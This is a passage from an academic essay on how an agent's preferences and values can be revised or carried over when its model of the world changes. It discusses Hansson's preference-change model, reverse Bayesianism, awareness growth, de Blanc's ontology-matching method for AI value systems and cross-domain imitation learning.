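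To accept a single new comparison, the agent cuts a chain of old preferences at its weakest link and moves the bottom piece above the top piece. In the chain A ≻ B ≻ C, for example, she cuts whichever of the two links ranks lower. She loses only one adjacent comparison this way, but she may reverse more comparisons than she has to, because the model puts the ranking of the links ahead of the number of reversals. If her old order is A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D, her weakest link is B ≻ C, and she learns that D ≻ A, she gets C ≻ D ≻ A ≻ B. This reverses four comparisons when three would have been enough.

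Theorem 3 is meant to show that every reasonable method of this type works in the same way. It concerns methods that always return a single complete order, and it uses four postulates:

- If the new information is consistent, the agent builds the new order entirely from it and from comparisons she already had.
- If the new information is inconsistent, she keeps her old order.
- Equivalent inputs have the same result.
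- If the result of revising by one statement is compatible with a second statement, then revising by both together gives that same result.

According to the theorem, a method satisfies these postulates if and only if each old order has a ranking of its adjacent comparisons from which the procedure produces the same results as the method. The proof derives this ranking from the method's results. To find out whether A ≻ B outranks B ≻ C, we revise ABC by C ≻ A and see which of the two survives.

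The theorem is correct for three options but fails for four. A counterexample is the method that moves to the nearest order by Kendall tau distance and breaks ties with a fixed list of all the orders. It satisfies the first postulate, because if two neighbours had changed places without support from the new information, swapping them back would give a nearer order. It satisfies the fourth because an order that comes first among many candidates still comes first when some of the others drop out. It can easily be made to satisfy the other two. If an agent with the order ABCD learns that D ≻ A, three orders tie for nearest. If BDAC comes first of the three in the list, the agent gives up both A ≻ B and C ≻ D. The step-by-step procedure never gives up both, whatever the ranking, because it cuts only one link.

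The counterexample matters because BDAC is a reasonable result. It keeps A ≻ C and B ≻ D, which the model treats only as consequences of the adjacent comparisons. Someone might have compared A with C directly and be surer of that judgement than of any adjacent comparison, and a ranking of adjacent comparisons can't represent that.

The model gives each complete order its own ranking but doesn't specify how the new order's ranking relates to the old one's. In CABD, the neighbouring comparisons are C ≻ A, A ≻ B and B ≻ D. Only A ≻ B had a rank before, because C ≻ A is new and B ≻ D was previously an implied comparison.

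### Three possible sources

Haret and Wallner describe a higher-ranked comparison as "more intensely held, or less eagerly given up", but these are different properties, and the strength of a preference is a poor predictor of whether an agent will give it up. A person can want something badly one week and not at all the next, or mildly prefer the same brand of tea for forty years.

Giving up the weaker adjacent preference keeps the stronger one, but it doesn't necessarily protect what the diner cared about getting. She preferred A to B by six points and B to C by only four, so she would give up the second preference and get CAB. If only two restaurants are open, she loses more by her old standard when she reverses the larger gap. But her total regret, counting each menu once, was lower under BCA.

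Another possible source is the difference between ends and means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions someone who prefers fluoride toothpaste because she believes it prevents cavities. If she has to give up either this preference or her preference for healthy teeth, she should give up the one for toothpaste, because she only wanted it for the sake of her teeth. Similarly, if the medieval physician wanted balanced humours only as a means to health, he can stop wanting them and still want his patients to be healthy.

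I think this is the most convincing of the three sources, but it doesn't reach very far.

It separates preferences into two tiers but doesn't help with conflicts within the upper one. The diner's three comparisons are all matters of taste, and none is a means to another. Followers of Hume hold that reason can criticise a preference only if it is inconsistent or derived from other preferences through beliefs. If they are right, ends have no counterpart to the explanatory power that ranks a law of nature above a single fact. This is why the agent with the temperature goal is stuck. If it had wanted the temperature only to keep some plants alive, it could have asked what keeps plants alive according to quantum physics.

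The remaining source is the agent's own behaviour, where a comparison ranks higher if she would in fact keep it. The proof of Theorem 3 derives its ranking this way. The obvious objection is that the ranking then comes from the choice it is supposed to guide. Suppose the diner asks whether to keep A ≻ B or B ≻ C, and we tell her to keep A ≻ B because it ranks higher. If "ranks higher" only means that she would keep it, we have told her to do whatever she was going to do.

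The best reply is that a ranking derived from some choices can still guide others. Decision theorists derive utilities from an agent's choices among simple gambles and then use them to evaluate complicated ones. Similarly, if an agent who follows the procedure would keep A ≻ B over B ≻ C, and B ≻ C over C ≻ D, she is committed to keeping A ≻ B over C ≻ D, even if she has never faced that choice. The ranking therefore guides her later choices, but only by making them consistent with her earlier ones. It gives her no reason for the earlier ones, and an agent who made them by tossing a coin would pass the test as long as the results were transitive.

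One could also treat the choices as evidence of a state of mind that causes them, as a thermometer reading is evidence of a temperature. This avoids the circularity, but it requires an account of what that state of mind is, and the choices may be misleading evidence of it. Messerli and Reuter (2023), in *Can commitments cause counterpreferential choices?*, report three studies in which people sometimes chose an option they liked less because they had made a commitment. So a person whose choices still fit A ≻ B may be keeping a promise, even if they like B more.

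### A new option in the middle

An ontology shift creates a further problem even for an agent with a complete and well-founded ranking. Suppose the diner ranks A ≻ B above B ≻ C, and her new description of the world contains an option X that falls between A and B. Her order is now A ≻ X ≻ B ≻ C. A and B are no longer neighbours, and A ≻ B now follows from A ≻ X and X ≻ B, neither of which has a rank. If new options fall between every pair of neighbours, none of her ranked comparisons links neighbours any more.

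She could give both new links the rank of the old one. If she then learns that C ≻ A, she cuts B ≻ C and gets CAXB, which agrees with the CAB she would have reached before. But the two new links now tie, so if she learns that B ≻ A, which used to require only a swap of two neighbours, her ranking of the links doesn't determine whether the top three places should be XBA or BAX.

Ranking links by strength has a stranger effect, which is that adding an option can change how the diner reorders the old ones. Suppose A, B and C have utilities of 10, 4 and 0. The weakest link is B ≻ C, with a gap of four, so when she learns that C ≻ A, she gives up B ≻ C and puts both A and B below C. Adding X, with a utility of 6.5, splits the gap of six between A and B into gaps of 3.5 and 2.5, which makes X ≻ B the weakest link. When she learns that C ≻ A, she now gets BCAX, with B above C, although X has nothing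 to do with C and she likes the three old options exactly as much as before.

Gärdenfors's conditions on entrenchment carry over only a little from the old ranking. A ≻ X and X ≻ B together entail A ≻ B, so the less entrenched of the two new links can't be more entrenched than A ≻ B was. The conditions don't determine which link that is, and they don't limit how entrenched the other can be.

*Preference Change*, by Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, presents a model for cases where unforeseen possibilities come to light. Like Hansson's model, it keeps changes small, and it also lets the agent reason by default from partial preferences. A default could fill the gap in the diner's ranking, but the default would itself need some justification.

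### Ranking reasons instead

Sometimes the agent knows why she preferred A to B, and this can determine the ranks of the new links. Suppose a traveller firmly prefers a train to an equally fast plane because the train causes lower emissions. She then discovers a coach, which also has low emissions but is slow, and ranks it between the other two. Her preference for the coach over the plane rests on emissions, while her preference for the train over the coach rests only on speed. If she cares more about emissions than speed, only the link between the coach and the plane should inherit the firmness of her old preference.

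*Preference, priorities and belief* (2009) develops this approach formally. It derives preferences over objects from a ranked list of properties, an idea from optimality theory in linguistics. To compare two objects, the agent goes down the list to the first property that only one of them has, and prefers the object that has it. The same list ranks new objects, as long as the agent can tell which of the listed properties they have. In legal theory, Maranhão and colleagues (2022) make a related distinction between norms and the obligations they give rise to, so that a change in the law can target either.

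A strict list is a crude way to combine reasons, because a tiny advantage on the first property outweighs all advantages further down. Less rigid methods have difficulties too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1986 result by Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause that applies the impossibility theorems about voting to one person's conflicting reasons. No rule that meets four plausible conditions can always combine the separate rankings for each reason into a single complete and transitive ranking.

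Some philosophers and psychologists also doubt that reasons come before preferences. Robert Nozick held that people assign weights to their reasons while deciding, rather than discovering weights that were already there. Others think that many reasons are rationalisations people produce after forming an overall preference. In those cases, ranking preferences by their reasons would be circular in the same way as ranking them by choices. Some preferences, perhaps including the diner's, have no reasons behind them.

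Still, reasons do better than comparisons when a shift changes the options but leaves the relevant properties intact. The traveller can rank a coach, an airship or a vehicle nobody has thought of yet, if she can find out its speed and emissions. The agent with the temperature goal can't rank new options this way, because the shift affects the property itself. Classical temperature has two successors in quantum physics, and neither has a rank on the old list.

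## What is there to preserve when the options split, merge or vanish?

The agent with the temperature goal began with one quantity and ended with two. It can't use the methods for revising preferences, because they all compare an old ranking with a new ranking of the same things. Kendall tau distance works only if both orders contain the same options, and the correlation between two utility functions can be computed only if both assign a number to every outcome. A ranking of comparisons can preserve a comparison only if both of its options still exist.

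An ontology shift can add an option, split one into several, merge two into one, or show that one never existed. De Blanc's method, which matches one whole model to another, is meant to handle all four cases at once, but they are quite different problems.

### Adding an option

Hansson's model of preference change has an operation called addition for introducing a new option. Suppose a Danish restaurant (D) opens near the diner who ranks A ≻ B ≻ C. She can put D anywhere on her list (DABC, ADBC, ABDC or ABCD) without reversing any of her old comparisons. Minimal change preserves those comparisons but doesn't help her place D.

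Economists noticed the same gap in their own theory. Karni and Vierø quote Kelvin Lancaster, who complained in 1966 that when the set of goods changes, nothing can be inferred about a consumer's new preferences, even from a complete map of her preferences among the original n goods. He called a theory that couldn't use such information "a remarkably empty one".

Cadilhac and colleagues get more out of the old preferences by recording which of them depend on which. Their model uses CP-nets, which are networks of conditional preferences. In their example, someone flying from Paris to Hong Kong prefers to travel by day. On a day flight she would like a stop, but on an overnight flight she would rather go nonstop. Her preference about stops depends on the time of travel, and this is enough to rank all four trips:

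1. by day with a stop
2. by day nonstop
3. overnight nonstop
4. overnight with a stop

A trip that goes against more of her preferences is worse. If two trips go against one preference each, the worse trip is the one that goes against a preference that other preferences depend on. This is why the nonstop day flight beats the nonstop overnight flight.

Another of their agents prefers fish to soup and coffee to tea. She discovers chocolate and likes it, but her other preferences have nothing to do with it, so they all stay. Then she discovers wine, and wants white with fish and red with soup. Her choice of wine depends on what she eats, but she still prefers fish to soup whichever wine she drinks, so again she has nothing to revise.

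The turmeric example is harder. She eats a delicious soup, asks what is in it, and from then on prefers soup to fish whenever turmeric is available. Cadilhac and colleagues show that her old preference for fish survives only when there is no turmeric. If she had come to prefer soup without turmeric too, she would have changed her mind about soup in general.

The network also supplies a kind of entrenchment. When several revisions would change the same number of preferences, the agent tries to keep the preferences that depend on the fewest other things. This doesn't break the diner's tie between BCA and CAB, because all her comparisons concern a single question, where to eat. The model then keeps only what the tied revisions share, which leaves her with just C ≻ A.

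When the agent has no preference about something, the model predicts her behavior by treating her as indifferent. That may be harmless for a diner, but the agent with the temperature goal has no preferences about any quantum state, so the model would treat it as indifferent to all of them.

### Splitting an option

Discovering turmeric adds an option and also splits an old one, since soup becomes soup with turmeric and soup without it. Cadilhac and colleagues attach the old preference to the plain soup. That is right if none of the soups she used to pass over contained turmeric. If half of them did and she never noticed, her old preference was about a mixture of the two, and it is not obvious that it applies to either kind of soup alone.

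Hansson's model can't represent a split directly, because its options are complete alternatives that exclude one another. The agent would have to subtract the old option and then add its parts. But once the diner has subtracted B, nothing in the model connects B to B₁ and B₂. She could rank B₁ first and B₂ last without reversing any comparison that remains.

Philosophers and economists have studied splits more thoroughly for beliefs than for values. Jon Williamson argued in 2003 that changes of language are a serious challenge for Bayesians, who normally define probabilities over a fixed language. He outlined a method for handling such changes in finite propositional languages, but it deals only with degrees of belief, not values.

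Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, go further by covering preferences as well. They define a state as a list of what each act would lead to, so two acts and two consequences give four states. Suppose the agent discovers a third consequence, as Columbus did when he reached a continent nobody in Europe had considered. Each act then has three possible consequences, which gives nine states, the old four and five new ones. If she discovers a third act instead, there are eight states, because each of the old four splits in two, one for each consequence the new act could have.

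Either way, the agent keeps the ratios between her old probabilities. Suppose the four states had probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If she discovers a consequence and gives the five new states 0.5 between them, the old states drop to 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05. If she discovers an act, the state that had 0.4 splits into two states that total 0.4, and likewise for the others. Karni and Vierø call this reverse Bayesianism because new possibilities appear and the old ones scale down in proportion, the reverse of ordinary Bayesian learning, which removes possibilities and scales up the rest.

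They derive this rule from axioms about preferences. Under one axiom, discovering a new consequence doesn't change the agent's preference between two acts that differ only on the old states. Under another, the same holds for newly discovered acts, with each old state replaced by the group of states it has split into. Under a further axiom, invariant risk preferences, she ranks gambles over the old consequences exactly as she did before, so her old utilities carry over unchanged. They therefore assume that old values survive, and derive what happens to beliefs.

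Karni and Vierø's theory covers added options and new consequences. A newly discovered act can split the states, which describe what might happen, but the theory never splits the consequences, which are what the agent values. It also doesn't determine the utility of a new consequence or the probabilities of the new states. On the probabilities, Karni and Vierø reply that standard Bayesian theory doesn't dictate an agent's starting probabilities either.

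### Formally alike, with opposite answers

Other writers have treated preserving ratios as a general rule for beliefs. Richard Bradley, for example, applies it to every kind of growing awareness. If someone gives a probability of 0.2 to tomorrow being cold and cloudy, and then realises that it might or might not also be humid, the probabilities of the two more detailed possibilities should still add up to 0.2.

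In *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, Mahtani (2020) uses two examples to show that no such rule can be right in general. In one, a guest is staying with Bob, who rents a room from a landlord living in the same flat. The guest hears singing from the shower and assigns probability 0.5 to the singer being the landlord and 0.5 to it being Bob. The guest knows of no other tenant, so "a tenant is singing" also gets 0.5. Then it occurs to the guest that there may be another tenant.

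The landlord used to be as likely as Bob and as likely as "a tenant". The guest can't keep both ratios without giving the other tenant a probability of zero. The sensible course is to keep the landlord as likely as Bob and let the probability of "a tenant" rise.

In the other example, someone is about to see a fair coin tossed and thinks that the tails side always shows a lion. She gives heads, tails and "lion" a probability of 0.5 each. Then she realises that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. She should keep heads and tails equally probable and lower her probability for "lion".

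The two cases have the same structure. "A tenant" and "tails" are the broad categories, and Bob and the lion are the only members the person had thought of. But the guest should preserve the ratio for the narrow category, while the person watching the coin should preserve the ratio for the broad one. Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction on the rule could get both cases right.

Mahtani thinks the answer lies in attitudes people have before they become aware of a possibility. A first-time guest in what looks like shared accommodation would be only mildly surprised to meet another tenant, while an old friend who had often stayed in the flat would be astonished. Neither had thought about another tenant, so the difference must come from something in their minds other than their conscious probabilities. This conflicts with the view of Cadilhac and colleagues that nobody can desire a thing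 without having any idea of it. Mahtani allows for exceptions, perhaps including radically new concepts, which an ontology shift may involve.

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, object to reverse Bayesianism on other grounds. In one of their examples, someone wonders whether tonight's film is a thriller or a comedy, and whether it is in French or German. She then realises that its language might be difficult or easy. She thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded and would choose a film with easy language, and she associates easy language with thrillers, so she becomes more confident that the film is a thriller. She only drew a finer distinction within the old possibilities, yet it was reasonable for her to change the ratio between the probabilities of two of them.

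A defender could say that her awareness first grew without changing the ratio, and that she then changed her mind in the ordinary way. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because only the growth in awareness would explain the change of mind. They conclude that there is no general notion of conservative change for such cases, because no clear line separates the beliefs that a discovery affects from those it doesn't. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, they keep a restricted version, on which two old possibilities keep their ratio if the new one is not evidence for either over the other. They present it as a description of those cases, not as a norm.

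Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, thinks Mahtani's examples show that an agent must first revise the set of possibilities she is aware of, and only then extend her beliefs to the new set. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that orthodox Bayesianism can handle new possibilities because becoming aware of something always refines the possibilities that were there before. On this view, even discovering a new continent divides up an old possibility such as "something else". Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent could make sense of "something else" without already grasping everything it covers. Values add a further difficulty, because an agent would need a utility for "something else" before she had any idea what was in it.

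### Merging and vanishing

None of these theories is designed for merged options, but the smallest change is easy to work out. Suppose the diner learns that the Afghan and Chinese restaurants are one kitchen selling the same dishes under two names. She has to give up A ≻ C, and also either A ≻ B or B ≻ C.

If m options lie between the two that merge, she loses m + 1 comparisons, and there are m + 1 equally good places for the merged option. Both numbers are the same as when she came to prefer C to A, so in this respect merging is no harder than an ordinary revision, and it leaves the same tie between places.

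Hansson's subtraction seems to break the tie, but the result depends arbitrarily on which name the diner drops from her list. If she drops "Chinese", A ≻ B remains and the kitchen ranks above the Bangladeshi restaurant. If she drops "Afghan", B ≻ C remains and the kitchen ranks below it.

Utilities don't settle it either, because Jeffrey's average for "A or C" needs separate probabilities for A and C, and after the merger there is no difference between getting A and getting C.

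Subtraction works well when an option vanishes. If the diner learns that the Bangladeshi restaurant never existed, she crosses it out and still prefers A to C. (If she had never compared A with C, and her model doesn't require transitivity, she has no preferences left.) Karni and Vierø treat the loss of a possibility as ordinary Bayesian learning, in which the probabilities of the impossible states drop to zero and those of the others scale up. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later developed a version in which the discovery of a new consequence can also rule out old states.

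Cadilhac and colleagues let the agent keep a preference for something she believes impossible. A terminally ill person can still prefer to be healthy, and circumstances sometimes change. When the agent chooses, she ignores outcomes she thinks she can't reach and picks the best of those that remain.

This suits the patient better than it suits the medieval physician, since balanced humours will never become achievable. If the physician also had views about fever and pain, he can still rank his patients' conditions by those. But if he wanted only balanced humours, removing the states in which a patient has them leaves him with no reason to prefer one treatment to another. Removing an option is harmless only if the agent's reasons for ranking the other options don't depend on it.

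### One newt or three

An invented example shows why splitting is harder than the other cases. A conservation fund values each species at 1 and scores a plan by adding up the values of the species it would save. Plan X saves the newt, Y saves the trout, and Z saves the trout and the heron. Then biologists announce that the newt is really three species, and someone proposes a new plan, W, that would save two of the three.

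The fund could keep its rule of valuing each species at 1, or it could keep its old verdicts on the plans by giving each newt species a value of one third.

| Plan | Saves | Old value | Keeping the rule | Keeping the verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | the newt, now three species | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Y | the trout | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Z | the trout and the heron | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| W | two of the newt species | none | 2 | 2/3 |

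Both policies are conservative, but they conflict. Keeping the rule moves X above Z and ranks the new plan above Y, while keeping the verdicts leaves X below Z and ranks the new plan below Y.

Unequal shares can keep the verdicts just as equal shares of a third do. The old value of X fixes only the total for the three newts, as Bradley's rule fixes only the total for humid and dry weather. The fund could value one newt species at 0.8 and the others at 0.1 each. As long as no species has a negative value, saving two of them can't be worth more than 1, so W can't beat Y.

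Counting changed comparisons favors keeping the verdicts, which changes none of the three old ones. Keeping the rule changes two, because X was level with Y and below Z and is now above both. This is a weak argument, though, because the count includes only comparisons. It leaves out the principle that every species matters equally, which the fund gives up if it keeps its verdicts.

A defender of the rule can say that the fund's values never changed. The fund cared about the number of species saved, and it has learned that X saves more than it thought. Likewise, the diner who was told that her sushi was old stopped wanting to eat it, but she did not change her ranking of the possible states.

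This point clearly has some merit. Suppose the fund learns that the reported heron does not exist. Z would then save only the trout, as Y does. Keeping the verdict that Z is better would not be a sensible way to be conservative, because the fund would be willing to pay extra for nothing.

But the newts differ from the heron because X saves the same animals as before, whereas Z turned out to save fewer than the fund expected. Whether the fund has learned something important about the newts depends on what the biologists found. They may have discovered that the three populations stopped interbreeding a million years ago. Or they may have adopted a stricter definition of "species" without discovering anything about newts, in which case keeping the rule would triple the value of X just because the definition changed.

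Even if the discovery is real, the right response can differ between funds with the same old values. One fund might exist to prevent the loss of separate evolutionary lines, while another pays for schoolchildren to see wild animals. If both have always valued each species at 1, the first should raise the value of X to 3, since there were always three lines to lose. The second should leave it at 1 if the children can't tell the newts apart.

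This is Mahtani's argument applied to values. Keeping the rule preserves the ratio between a single newt species and the trout, just as the guest kept Bob as likely as the landlord. Keeping the verdicts preserves the ratio between newts as a group and the trout, just as the person watching the coin kept tails as likely as heads. Both funds started with the same numbers, so no procedure that relies on those numbers alone can give each fund the right answer.

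A further purpose behind the rule distinguishes the two funds. A fund that values species for their own sake has no such purpose to consult. Mahtani's proposal suggests asking instead what the trustees would have said if someone had raised the possibility of hidden species earlier.

Their plans might also have shown it. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson argue that, special cases aside, an agent should not expect her preferences to reverse when she becomes aware of more. If she prefers the beach to staying home, but predicts that she would prefer home if she were better informed, she should be willing to pay now to prevent herself from staying home later, and so to act on less information. By the same reasoning, a fund that is sure the newt will turn out to be three species, and sure that it will follow its rule, should already rank X above Z. A fund that means to keep its verdicts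 has no reason to rank them that way.

This helps only if the trustees had some settled disposition, even a hidden one, about how to count newts, because the fund's plans can't reveal an attitude it never had. Steele and Stefánsson take an agent's basic values as given and set aside cases in which growing awareness transforms those values.

### Does AGM choose?

AGM can represent the fund's problem if we write its values as sentences. Let r be the rule that each species is worth 1, s the belief that the newt is a single species, and v the verdict that saving the newt is worth 1. The fund accepts all three, and r and s entail v. Then it learns that the newt is three species. Since values add, r now implies that saving the newt is worth 3, so the fund can't keep both r and v.

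The AGM postulates allow the fund to keep either the rule or the verdict. The news contradicts s, so by Rott's first observation neither revision is clearly the smaller change. The fund may treat either worlds where the rule holds or worlds where the verdict holds as nearer.

Whether entrenchment favours the rule depends on how the fund arrived at its verdicts. If the trustees wrote the rule into their charter and worked out the value of each species from it, the rule explains the verdicts much as a law of nature explains single facts, and entrenchment might favour keeping it. But if they considered the newt, the trout and the heron one at a time, and an accountant noticed later that they had given each a value of 1, the rule only summarises the verdicts, and the trustees might drop it without regret.

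With a belief base, each of these histories leads to a definite answer. In both, the smallest change is to drop the belief that the newt is one species. If the basic sentences are the rule and that belief, the fund also loses the verdict, which it held only as a consequence. If they are the three verdicts and that belief, the fund keeps the verdicts but loses the rule.

So minimal change can settle what to keep once we know whether the rule or the verdicts were basic. But both histories produce the same utility function, which assigns 1 each to the newt, the trout and the heron. An agent that inherits only those numbers can't tell which one it was supposed to keep.

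## Can a value be carried over by the closest match between two models?

The conservation fund couldn't tell from its numbers whether to keep its rule or its verdicts. The method in de Blanc's 2011 paper translates a value without using such numbers. It finds the closest match between the old model of the world and the new one, then derives the new values from that match. This is a kind of minimal change principle, but it minimizes the difference between the two models.

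### How the method works

The method applies to finite state models. In such a model the world is always in one of a fixed number of states, which the agent can't observe directly. At each step the agent acts, for example by moving left. The world then enters a state that depends, perhaps only probabilistically, on the action and the previous state, and the agent gets a sensor reading that depends on the new state.

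The old model is O₀ and the new one is O₁. Both have the same actions and possible sensor readings. For each action x, the matrix T₀ˣ has one column per old state, listing the probability of each possible next state. The matrix A₀ also has one column per old state, listing the probability of each sensor reading. T₁ˣ and A₁ are the corresponding matrices for the new model.

To translate its value, the agent needs a map φ from new states to old ones. The map is stochastic, so it can match a new state to several old states, each with some probability. If U is the old utility function, the new one is U∘φ, which makes a new state worth the weighted average of the old states it matches. For example, if φ matches a new state to an old state worth 10 with probability 0.7 and to one worth 0 with probability 0.3, the new state is worth 7. Every new state gets a value this way, but none can be worth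 more than the best old state.

De Blanc sets three requirements for φ:

- It should depend only on the structure of the two models, and not on the names of their states.
- If the models have exactly the same structure, it should match each state to its counterpart.
- If they have nearly the same structure, it should nearly do so.

The third requirement matters most in practice. Both models describe the same reality, so de Blanc expects them to resemble each other.

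To measure the resemblance, de Blanc adds a map in the other direction, φ⁻¹, which need not be a true inverse. Each model should then be able to simulate the other. To predict an action's result in the new model, the agent can translate its state into the old model, predict the result there, and translate that back, so φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ. The old model's sensor readings for the translated state should also be close to the new model's readings for the original state, so A₀φ should be close to A₁. Both conditions should also hold with the two models exchanged.

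Closeness here means a low Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly a distribution Q approximates the true distribution P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) log [P(i)/Q(i)]

It is zero if the two are the same, and infinite if Q rules out something that can happen. If the true chances are 50–50 and the approximation is 90–10, the divergence is 0.51 with natural logarithms. If the two change places, it is 0.37. For matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of the columns. The agent chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise the total

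Σₓ D(T₁ˣ‖φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁‖A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ‖φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀‖A₁φ⁻¹)

(The printed formula applies both maps to the sensor matrices, whose dimensions don't allow it. The version here follows de Blanc's explanation in words.)

In a forum thread about Peter de Blanc's paper *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, one commenter asked why anyone should use this divergence, since it isn't symmetric. The asymmetry matters little here, because the divergence is calculated twice, with each model treated as the true one in turn, and the sum is the same whichever model is called the old one. Another commenter thought that choosing an ontology raises so many hard philosophical problems that it was premature to look for specific algorithms.

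### A corridor with an extra cell

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and stays put if it tries to walk through an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the rightmost cell has a utility of 1 and the others have 0. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc thinks it should still stand at the right end, or conceivably one step short of it, since the corridor is longer than expected.

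The program found the maps by hill-climbing: it started from random values and kept making small improvements. This can end at a match that is only better than its near neighbours, so de Blanc ran the program ten times and kept the best result:

| New cell | Matching old cell |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

Only the new right end matches the old one, so it has a utility of 1 and the other four cells have 0, as de Blanc had hoped.

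The match isn't perfect. In the new model, a move right from the second cell leads to the third. φ matches the new second cell to the old second cell, from which a move right leads to the old third cell. φ⁻¹ then sends that mostly to the new fourth cell, so the simulation gives the correct answer, the new third cell, a probability of only 0.28. Some error is unavoidable, because crossing five cells takes four moves and crossing four takes three.

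The same map gives reasonable results for some other goals. If the agent preferred to be as far right as possible, with utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the five new cells get about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. But if it only wanted to stand in the third cell of the old corridor, the new fourth cell gets a utility of 1 and the new third cell about 0.5, so the agent moves to the fourth. This is right if it wanted to be next to the right end, and wrong if it wanted to be two steps from the left end. Both goals had the same utilities in the old corridor, so the agent has the same problem as the fund with its newts.

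The right end was also an easy goal to carry over because the agent can see it. The sensor term penalises any map that matches the new right end to a cell that looks different. De Blanc wanted agents to have goals about the world beyond their sensors, and the corridor hardly tests such goals.

### The missing utility function

The total that the agent minimises does not include U, so two agents with opposite goals and the same models would use the same φ. The method also weights every state equally, so it may accept a bad match for the two states an agent cares about if that improves the matches for a hundred others.

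The criterion for choosing the match could also include a term for the value. Mapping the old utility function U to the new ontology and back gives U∘φ∘φ⁻¹, and the distance between this function and U measures how much of the value is lost. In the corridor example, the goal of standing at the right end is almost unchanged by this mapping. The goal of standing in the third cell becomes a utility of 0.86 in that cell and 0.13 in the second.

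*Extension & Universality* (2015) takes the value into account differently, by proposing that the agent's best decision should stay the best after a good change of ontology, under a best map roughly like de Blanc's. As the essay notes, this condition still needs to be stated precisely. It would also have the fund keep its old verdicts, which is wrong for a fund that had always cared about separate evolutionary lines.

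Neither addition helps when two maps fit equally well. Suppose an agent controls a lamp in a sealed room. In its old model the lamp is either lit or dark, pressing a switch changes one into the other, and the agent's only sensor always gives the same reading. The agent wants the lamp lit. It then adopts a new theory of electricity, in which the two states are "current" and "no current", and pressing the switch again changes one into the other. In both models,

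T = (0 1; 1 0) and A = (1 1)

where the semicolon separates the rows of T. The agent can match "current" to "lit" and "no current" to "dark", or the other way round. Either way each model simulates the other perfectly, so the total is zero, and the old utilities survive the trip there and back. But one map makes the agent want current and the other makes it want none.

With only one action, the agent can't do anything about its goal. If it can also wait, which leaves the lamp as it is, the two maps still fit equally well but lead to opposite behaviour. If the agent knows there is no current, it should press the switch once and then wait under one map, and just wait under the other.

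A person would match "current" to "lit" because she knows how lamps work. De Blanc's first requirement rules out using that knowledge, since it makes the names of the states irrelevant. No single map can meet the first two requirements here. Swapping the two new states leaves the new model's structure unchanged, so a map that depends only on structure has to treat them alike and can't match each to a different old state. The program would still return one of the two perfect matches, but which one would depend on its random starting values.

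A defender could reply that a real agent has better sensors, and that the tie would disappear if the agent felt any warmth from the lamp. It is enough for some sequence of actions to lead to different readings, which is how the corridor agent can tell its second cell from its third although they look the same. This reply works for most everyday goals, but it means the method can be trusted only with differences that would eventually show up in what the agent perceives.

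De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc, limited to one class of models, and too slow for large ones. The paper leaves open what to do when the agent's sensors or motors are replaced, when the two models divide time into steps of different lengths, or when the states are continuous.

### Imitating a different body

Later work on matching models has come largely from robotics, where a robot may have to learn a task from an expert with a different body. The expert's states and the robot's have no common description, so the robot also needs a map from its own states to the expert's.

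Kim, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning*, let the robot translate its state into the expert's terms, work out what the expert would do there, and translate that action back. Their program chooses the maps by minimising

−J + λd

where J is how well the robot performs, d is the difference between the translated movements and the expert's own, and λ sets the balance between them. The d term resembles de Blanc's total. The J term is new, and it lets the tasks themselves help to choose the map. Each extra task tends to rule out some of the maps that fitted the earlier ones.

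In simulations where the correct map was known, the method's average error for two pendulums was 0.057, against 0.72 for the best rival method. For a robot arm seen from two viewpoints, it was 0.092 against 5.12. In another test, an arm that had learned its maps only from reaching for targets could use them to trace letters.

However, the program needs demonstrations of the practice tasks in both bodies. Similarly, an agent in an ontology shift would already have to know what achieving a few of its goals looks like in the new ontology. It could then use those goals to translate the rest. The agent with the lamp would need only one such goal. If it also wanted to save electricity, and knew that this meant "dark" in the old model and "no current" in the new one, its problem would be solved.

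Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, do without practice tasks. They use the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which compares distances inside one space with distances inside the other. A matching u assigns a share u(x, y) of each old point x to each new point y, and its cost is

Σ |d₀(x, x′) − d₁(y, y′)|² u(x, y) u(x′, y′)

The cost of a matching is low if it pairs points that are close together in one space with points that are close together in the other. The Gromov–Wasserstein distance is the square root of the lowest possible cost.

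Fickinger and colleagues' program taught a cart to swing up a pole, using one demonstration by a simulated pendulum. The pendulum's states take three numbers to describe, and the cart and pole's take five. They prove that, when the two worlds correspond exactly, the method finds the right behaviour only up to a rearrangement that preserves all distances. It can therefore confuse a behaviour with its mirror image, just as a table of distances between towns fits both a map of the country and the map's mirror image. When a two-legged walker imitated a running cheetah, it learned to run forwards or backwards depending on the program's random seed.

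This is the lamp problem in a much richer setting. Fickinger and colleagues suggest running the program with several seeds to find a good result, which works if someone can recognise one. An observer can do this for a walker by seeing which way it runs, but an agent that has lost its old categories has no such check on its goal.

More recent work often adds known correspondences, or anchors. *Weakly Supervised Correspondence Learning* (2022) uses loosely paired examples, partly because maps learned without them can collapse many states into one. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents Gromov–Wasserstein matching as the tool for spaces with no common measure, and lists an anchor-based method as an alternative when anchor pairs are available. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), a translation must map each case's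 description in one ontology to its description in the other, so every case is an anchor.

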